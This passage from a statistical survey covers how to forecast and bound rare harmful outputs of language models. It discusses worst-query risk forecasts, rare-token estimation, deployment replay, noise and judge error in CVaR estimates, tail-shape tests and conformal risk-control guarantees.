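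A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers drew 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term, such as the name of an essential ingredient. The method's log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest failure probability in the test set. When the worst failure probability was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 afterwards, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. A developer would also need to know how often it predicts a crossing that does not happen.

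None of these forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Jones and colleagues are optimistic in expecting the method to work for billions of prompts. They reason that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But with 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores cover a single factor of ten, from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for a billion prompts extends the line by six more factors of ten.

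### Forecasting without going beyond the test

Angell and colleagues made a more cautious forecast with their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% to a test set and treated the other 70% as prompts from future users. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The researchers report that this formula reliably approximated the risk on the other 70%.

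The forecast is presented as an application of extreme value theory, but the calculation uses only the observed shares and does not fit a distribution to the tail. It therefore cannot predict a failure worse than the worst one in the test set. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ), the share of test prompts at or below τ, is 1, and the forecast is zero however many prompts users send.

The random split also made the task easier. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had some on both sides. The experiment shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar requests. To find out whether it works for new requests, the researchers would have to keep all the rewordings of a request on the same side.

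Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a single sentence to make their forecasts, although a model can reveal the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues' main contribution to forecasting is to suggest fitting the forecast line to their own estimates instead, which cover any response that a judge considers harmful.

### The chance of a rare output

Earlier research tried to estimate how often a failure occurs instead of how bad the worst prompt is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often random inputs of a given type, such as jumbled fragments of computer code, would lead a model to output one particular token (a word or part of a word). The model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

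"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on models with one, two or four layers, small enough to find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues later did, but they searched for inputs that produce the token instead of drawing responses from an unsafe model. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), needs no examples of the failure. It records the model's internal state on n ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, which gives n² artificial states, or more than four billion from 65,536 inputs.

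Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by QLD, and both beat ordinary random sampling. But importance sampling first has to find an input that causes the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

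Which method is best also depends on the cost of each type of error. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

One scoring rule gives 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low but only 1.4 to one that is ten times too high, where lower is better. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the choice of how heavily to penalize underestimates can reverse a ranking of methods. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, much as six successive one-in-ten steps make one in a million. When both types of error counted about equally, their method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A safety team that fears missing a catastrophe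 might therefore prefer QLD, while a team with little time to investigate false alarms might not.

The formula also gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produces for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice, and propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Both studies cover only tiny models and single tokens, so they provide little evidence of how well these methods would predict a chatbot's harmful answers.

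### When the forecast is too low

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt. But a user whose request fails may try a different approach, and successful attacks can spread, as the one on KataGo did.

The forecast can fail even if both assumptions hold, because the test may miss a rare group of dangerous prompts. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of containing at least one of these attacks, compared with 94% for a sample of 891. If the small sample contains none, a line through its highest scores describes only the ordinary prompts.

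Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The failure probability was the chance that the model's reply began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the actual worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

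These factors overstate the typical error because they come from the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small test. With larger tests, the direction of the error varied. For Qwen3-0.6B, the forecast of a similar measure was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The researchers suggest that some scores approach an upper limit, so the tail flattens while the line keeps rising. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

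They also prove that a close match between test prompts and real use does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Suppose two in every billion user prompts are of a dangerous type that never appears in the test. The test and user distributions are then almost identical by standard measures of similarity. Yet a billion user prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous type, and the forecast could be wrong by any amount.

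High-risk prompts may be more common in use than in the test. If prompts at every high level of risk are at most ten times as common, the developer can allow for this by forecasting for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.05 to 0.13. The factor of ten is hard to justify for prompts that nobody has seen.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test part and a large deployment part, then train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the actual worst cases. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But training for predictability alone can be dangerous. In a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability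 rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

On the WildChat prompts, the first training runs damaged the models so badly that most replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal in 79 of 80 checks and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The researchers have not tried the method on models with more than eight billion parameters.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing chatbot can get closer to real use by replaying its conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI had a new model write its own replies in recent conversations, counted the unwanted behaviours, and compared these counts with the rates after release. The comparison covered 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model release, including forecasts for GPT-5.4 that the researchers made before they knew the outcome.

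The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method can distinguish common behaviours from rare ones, but not that its estimates are the right size, since the correlation would be the same if every prediction were three times too high. Predicting change is a harder test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the forecast had the right direction 92% of the time among behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4. Compared with assuming that the old model's rate would continue, the forecast was more accurate for 8 of 11 behaviours with changes this large across the releases, but for only 3 of 9 with smaller changes.

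Replay avoids guessing what users will ask, but it counts failures instead of extrapolating from near misses, so it cannot measure the rarest ones. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

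## How far tail estimates can be trusted

A tail score depends on the few worst results in a test, and chance affects those results more than it affects the average. Even a policy that is equally good on every prompt will seem to do badly on some prompts if the evaluator runs each one only a few times.

### How noise creates a tail

Suppose a policy's true win rate is 70% on every prompt, like policy A's, and an evaluator runs four independent comparisons per prompt. By chance, the policy will win none of the four on 0.8% of prompts, one on 7.6% and two on 26.5%. The worst quarter then consists of all the prompts with no wins or one win, and some of those with two:

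CVaR at 0.25 = (0.0081 × 0 + 0.0756 × 0.25 + 0.1663 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.41

The robustness ratio is 0.41 / 0.70, or 0.58. A reader would conclude that the policy does much worse on some prompts than on others, even though all the prompts are equally hard.

The size of this false tail depends on the win rate. In the next table, each policy is equally good on every prompt, so the true ratio is always 1.

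| True win rate on every prompt | Expected CVaR at 0.25 | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A policy with a higher mean will therefore also look more robust, even if its results are no more consistent. Anyone who claims that a training method improved robustness has to rule out that it only raised the mean.

Testing too few prompts causes an error in the other direction. Horwitz and colleagues note that for most risk measures, no estimate from a sample is right on average. Suppose a policy wins 10% of the time on a quarter of all possible prompts and 90% on the rest, so its true CVaR at 0.25 is 0.10. A random test of 100 prompts contains 25 bad ones on average. The estimated CVaR rises if there are fewer, because good prompts enter the tail, but stays at 0.10 if there are more. The estimate therefore averages about 0.16, even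 if the evaluator knows each prompt's win rate exactly.

### Separating noise from real differences

The simplest remedy is to run each prompt more often. The false gap between the mean and CVaR halves each time the number of runs quadruples. For the 70% policy, the expected CVaR is 0.41 with 4 runs per prompt, 0.55 with 16, 0.63 with 64 and 0.66 with 256. But as Wang explains, repeated runs reduce only the noise from randomly drawn responses. The noise from the choice of prompts remains, and an evaluator with a fixed budget has to test fewer prompts to run each one more often.

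An evaluator can also split the runs, using half to choose the worst prompts and the other half to score them. The bad luck that put a prompt in the tail does not carry over to the other runs. The table shows the expected results for policies A and B on a test with many prompts and four runs per prompt. Policy B wins 90% of the time on three quarters of prompts and 10% of the time on the rest.

| Policy | True CVaR at 0.25 | Chosen and scored on all four runs | Chosen on two runs, scored on the other two |
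|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Splitting removes A's false tail but makes B look better than it is, because two runs are too few to identify the bad prompts reliably. About 15% of the prompts chosen for B are good ones that happened to lose. With many prompts, the ordinary estimate averages at or below the true CVaR and the split estimate averages at or above it, so together they give a useful range.

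Another remedy is to shrink each prompt's measured win rate towards the overall mean. With four runs, the measured win rates have a variance of 0.0525 across prompts for A and 0.1425 for B. Noise accounts for 0.21 / 4 = 0.0525 of A's variance and 0.09 / 4 = 0.0225 of B's, so real differences between prompts account for none of A's variance and 84% of B's. Standard shrinkage keeps only this share of each prompt's distance from the mean, so the estimate for a prompt with no wins in four runs moves from 0 to 0.70 for A and to 0.11 for B. An evaluator can estimate the noise from how much the runs of each prompt disagree.

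Shrinkage gives good estimates of win rates on individual prompts, but the shrunken rates vary less than the true ones, so a CVaR calculated from them tends to be too high. For B it would be 0.19.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates the average loss on the worst kinds of case when the data contain only one result per case, so the average for each kind can't be observed directly. The method trains a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from chosen attributes, such as a patient's age or the length of a prompt. It then selects the cases in the rest of the data with the highest predicted losses. To correct for errors in the predictions, it adds the average difference between the actual and predicted losses on those cases. The result is roughly the average actual loss on the held-out cases with the highest predicted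 losses, which follows the same principle as splitting the runs.

The choice of attributes limits what this method can find. Li and colleagues found that the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone. The method misses failures unrelated to any chosen attribute, because they average out.

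### How many cases the tail contains

Only αN of the N prompts in a test fall in the tail, and the others just help to locate the cut-off. Horwitz and colleagues had about a dozen of their 100 prompts in the tail, so the overlapping error bars in their results are unsurprising.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the uncertainty. For scores, where higher is better, it becomes

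standard error of CVaR ≈ SD[min(X, VaR_α)] / (α√N)

Here SD is the standard deviation, and min(X, VaR_α) replaces every score above the cut-off with the cut-off, so differences among those higher scores have no effect. The α in the denominator makes the error grow as the tail gets smaller. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of CVaR is 1.4 times that of the mean at α = 0.25 and 2.5 times at α = 0.05. Matching the precision of the mean therefore takes about twice as many prompts at α = 0.25 and six times as many at α = 0.05. If some prompts are rewordings of each other, the evaluator needs even more, because related prompts provide less information than independent ones.

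### What a bootstrap interval covers

Many researchers calculate the uncertainty in CVaR with a bootstrap. They draw N prompts at random with replacement from the N in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate CVaR. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This range shows how much CVaR might change with a different sample of prompts from the same source. It does not correct for a false tail, because every resample contains the same noisy win rates. For the 70% policy with four runs on each of 400 prompts, the interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.44, far below the true value of 0.70. Adding prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Resampling the runs as well would not help, because it adds more noise.

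A bootstrap also cannot produce a score worse than the worst one in the test. If a failure is too rare to appear in the test, it will not appear in any resample. The bootstrap interval does not reflect the judge's consistent errors or any difference between the test prompts and what users ask.

### Zhou's test of tail shape

CVaR measures the average result in the tail but not the tail's shape, which is how quickly results become rarer as they get worse. In a heavy tail, this happens slowly. Zhou tested whether tail shape can reveal a difference between language models that the mean and CVaR miss.

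The estimate uses a formula from extreme value theory for the amount y by which a result exceeds a high threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). With σ = 1, the chance of an excess above 10 is 2.8% if ξ is 0.5 and 0.005% if ξ is 0. If ξ is −0.5, the tail ends at 2, so an excess above 10 is impossible.

Four small open models each completed 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing how often models produce toxic text. Detoxify, a text classifier, scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

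1. Their means are equal within a set tolerance.
2. Their averages over the worst tenth are equal within a set tolerance.
3. Each model has at least 500 results beyond the threshold.
4. The formula fits those results, according to a standard statistical test.
5. The estimated shape changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

A pair that passed these checks also had to differ in shape by more than 0.10, with no overlap between the 95% intervals for the two shapes.

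Tail estimates based on too few results can be misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared the model Qwen2.5-3B with a version of itself that received random noise in its input. The estimated shapes were 0.69 and 0.97, and the formula fitted both sets of results. But the threshold kept only the worst 5% of results, so each estimate was based on just 100. With 30,000 prompts, the shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009.

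When the tail shape is near 0, detecting a difference d with 80% probability requires about 15.7/d² results beyond the threshold for each model. A difference of 0.10 requires 1,570 such results, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is set at the worst 5%, and a difference of 0.05 requires four times as many. Zhou presents the pilot result as one that a careless analyst would have published. Anyone who looked at the intervals, which ran from 0.24 to 1.00 and from 0.65 to 1.33, would already have had doubts.

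Detoxify's scores caused a different problem because they cannot exceed 1, and very toxic texts pile up just below that limit. On the raw scores at the worst 5%, the estimated shapes ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails, but the formula fitted only one of the four models. At the worst 1%, the estimated shape for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01, at the opposite extreme. Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. On this scale, the formula fitted all four models at the worst 1%, and the shapes lay between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light.

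The upper limit, which Zhou concludes produced the heavy tails, is probably only part of the explanation. For scores far below 1, the conversion is almost a logarithm, and taking logarithms turns any heavy tail of this type into one with a shape of 0. The conversion would therefore have lowered the shape estimates even without an upper limit. A tail's shape depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the model, so a published shape is hard to interpret unless the scale is also given.

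The choice of threshold produced one more false result. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the worst 5% to the worst 1%. At the worst 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed the first four checks, so an analyst who had tried only that threshold would have reported a difference. No pair showed a difference at the other four thresholds. Each model's estimates varied across thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, about as much as the apparent difference between the two models, and the pair failed the fifth check.

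In the final comparison, at the worst 1%, none of the six pairs met all the requirements. Five pairs differed too much in their means or tail averages. The sixth, again Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, differed in shape by 0.095, just below the required 0.10, and the intervals overlapped. A second scoring method, based on the probability a language model assigned to each text, also gave no valid result because the formula never fitted.

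The final comparison is weaker than the strict rules suggest. The worst 1% of 30,000 prompts is 300 results, fewer than the 500 that the third check requires. The fifth check cannot be completed, because no threshold lies two points beyond the 99th percentile. Zhou also chose this threshold and the new scale after seeing earlier results, as the paper acknowledges. These data therefore cannot support a claim about shape, although the models' tails may still differ.

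These problems affect estimates of a tail's shape but not measures of its size, such as CVaR. Mistral-Nemo's mean and its average over the worst tenth differed from those of the other models by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8, and detecting that difference doesn't require estimating a shape. Zhou considers the tail average the appropriate measure for this kind of test but did not examine how many prompts a reliable CVaR requires, so the paper doesn't support a CVaR based on a dozen prompts. Forecasts that extend a straight line through the worst test results assume a shape instead of estimating one, and Zhou's results suggest that this assumption would be hard to check.

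### Misgraded answers in the tail

Judges score some answers too high and others too low. These errors partly cancel in an average but not in the tail of lowest scores, because an answer scored too low is more likely to end up there than one scored too high.

Suppose a policy fails on 1% of prompts and the judge misgrades 2% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. In 10,000 answers, the judge will correctly flag 98 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is about 3%, which a reader might accept as close to the truth, but about two thirds of the flagged answers are good, so a list of the worst answers would consist mostly of grading errors.

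Graded scores have the same problem. If the true scores and the judge's errors both follow bell curves, and the errors have half the standard deviation of the true scores, then judge error accounts for a fifth of the distance between the mean and the tail average.

Zhou gives examples of extreme scores that are weak evidence of harm. Detoxify gave scores between 0.995 and 0.998 to three completions by Mistral-Nemo: a violent threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's rant full of swearing, and a description of an argument between passengers. When completions were scored by improbability, the extremes included a fragment of website code and a stray end marker. An evaluator who compared models on improbability scores would partly be measuring how often they write odd text.

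If the judge makes the same mistake each time, neither adding runs nor splitting them in half helps, because the mistake appears in both halves. It is better to choose the worst answers with one judge and score them with another, or to have people read them. The tail is small, so people can often read all of it. People also need to check a sample of the other answers, because a judge that misses real failures leaves them outside the tail.

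### Guaranteed bounds on tail risk

Some methods produce an upper limit on tail risk that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. Most use losses, where higher is worse, and treat each response as a separate case, so random variation between responses counts as part of the risk rather than as measurement error. The limit applies to the judge's scores, so any mistakes the judge makes carry over to it.

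*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on CVaR that holds for any sample size and any distribution, provided that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases and the losses have a known maximum. If more than 3% of future cases were worse than the worst of 100 test cases, a sample of 100 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all of them. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that at most 3% of future cases are worse than the worst test case. The method sorts the losses, extends this reasoning to all the ranks at once, and calculates CVaR from the most pessimistic distribution consistent with the resulting limits.

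The same example shows why such bounds are loose. Nothing in the data limits how bad the unseen 3% might be, so the method has to assume they have the maximum loss. If that is 1, they add 0.3 to the average loss over the worst tenth. In a test on recognising objects in photographs, the best bound on CVaR was 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207. An older technique gave an uninformative bound of 1.0. The best bound on the mean was much closer, at 0.055 against an actual value of 0.048.

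*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) used these bounds to choose a chatbot's system prompt, again assuming that the test queries resemble future ones. It compared 20 candidate prompts on 3,500 queries and required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would score 0.05 or less for toxicity. On new queries, the most helpful candidate overall exceeded this limit, while the most helpful candidate among those that met the requirement stayed within it. The requirement limits a quantile, so it does not restrict how toxic the remaining 7.5% of responses may be.

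Zollo and colleagues also tried to use toxicity scores for ordinary queries to bound the toxicity for queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Their method gives more weight to the ordinary queries that most resemble the hostile ones. It assumes that only the mix of queries changes, while the relation between a query and its score stays the same. The uncorrected bound on the median toxicity failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the actual 0.00083. The corrected bound held but was 0.01541, almost 19 times the actual value. Both results concern the median, and a bound on the tail would be harder to obtain.

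Chen, Shen and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that addresses the judge's mistakes. People and an automatic judge both score the responses to a set of calibration prompts. The method then finds the highest cut-off on the judge's scores that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings below a target, with a margin for sampling error. In use, the chatbot generates responses until one scores below the cut-off, and it can decline to answer if none does. The guarantee on the CVaR holds however much the judge disagrees with people, but a poor judge makes the chatbot discard more responses.

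The guarantee requires independent prompts from a fixed distribution, and it is approximate, becoming exact as the number of calibration prompts grows. The researchers tested it on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, and the average CVaR stayed within the target in every setting. However, Detoxify stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased version of Detoxify served as the judge. The researchers also repeated the main test only 15 times, which is too few to verify a 95% guarantee.

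*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests the 2025 method with only 200 calibration cases and compares it with a new one. The new method divides the range of possible losses at the calibration losses, which gives 201 intervals. If future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely. The new method draws many of these arrangements at random, gives each future case the highest loss in its interval and calculates CVaR for each arrangement. The bound is the 90th percentile of these CVaR values. Unlike the 2025 method, the new one has a guarantee for small samples.

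The next table shows results for labelling objects in photographs. The target was an average loss of 0.4 over the worst fifth of cases, to be met with a guaranteed probability of 90%. The closer the result is to the target, the less cautious the method was.

| Method | Share of trials within the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best bound from Snell and colleagues | 100% | 0.325 |
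| 2025 method | 84% | not reported |
| Shi and colleagues | 96% | 0.082 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the 2025 method fails when the calibration set is small. Part of the shortfall probably comes from their test, which used batches of 500, whereas the 2025 guarantee covers the CVaR of all future cases. Chance variation in batches of that size would by itself lower a true 90% to about 86%. Their own method's guarantee applies to the batch, so the comparison favours it. They tested it only on images and on the emotions in online comments, so its performance on a chatbot's responses is unknown.

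### Keeping tail risk down while the inputs change

All these guarantees depend on a known relation between the test cases and future ones, and that relation fails when users change their behaviour or start sharing an attack. The online method Chen and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't need this relation. It assumes only that losses stay within fixed limits, and it allows an adversary to choose each input after seeing the current cut-off. After every response, the method compares the loss with the target, then tightens or loosens the cut-off.

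The guarantee covers the responses the chatbot has already given. After T responses, their CVaR is at most the target plus an allowance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For the worst 15% of responses, with losses between 0 and 1, the allowance's main term is still about 0.14 after 10,000 responses, which is more than the researchers' target of 0.1.

The results were much better than this worst case. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on a steady stream of responses, one that gradually became more toxic, and one with sudden jumps. Excluding the first 100 rounds, CVaR stayed close to 0.1 in all three. A fixed cut-off calibrated on the first 1,000 cases kept CVaR far below the target because it rejected many more responses than necessary. Detoxify again replaced human raters.

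This method would be hard to use on a live chatbot because it needs a trustworthy score for each response before it can adjust the cut-off. If an automatic judge supplies the scores, the guarantee applies to those scores, not to actual harm. The method also cannot prevent the first severe failure of a new kind, because it becomes stricter only after a failure has happened. That delay is acceptable for rude answers but not for a response that helps someone build a weapon.
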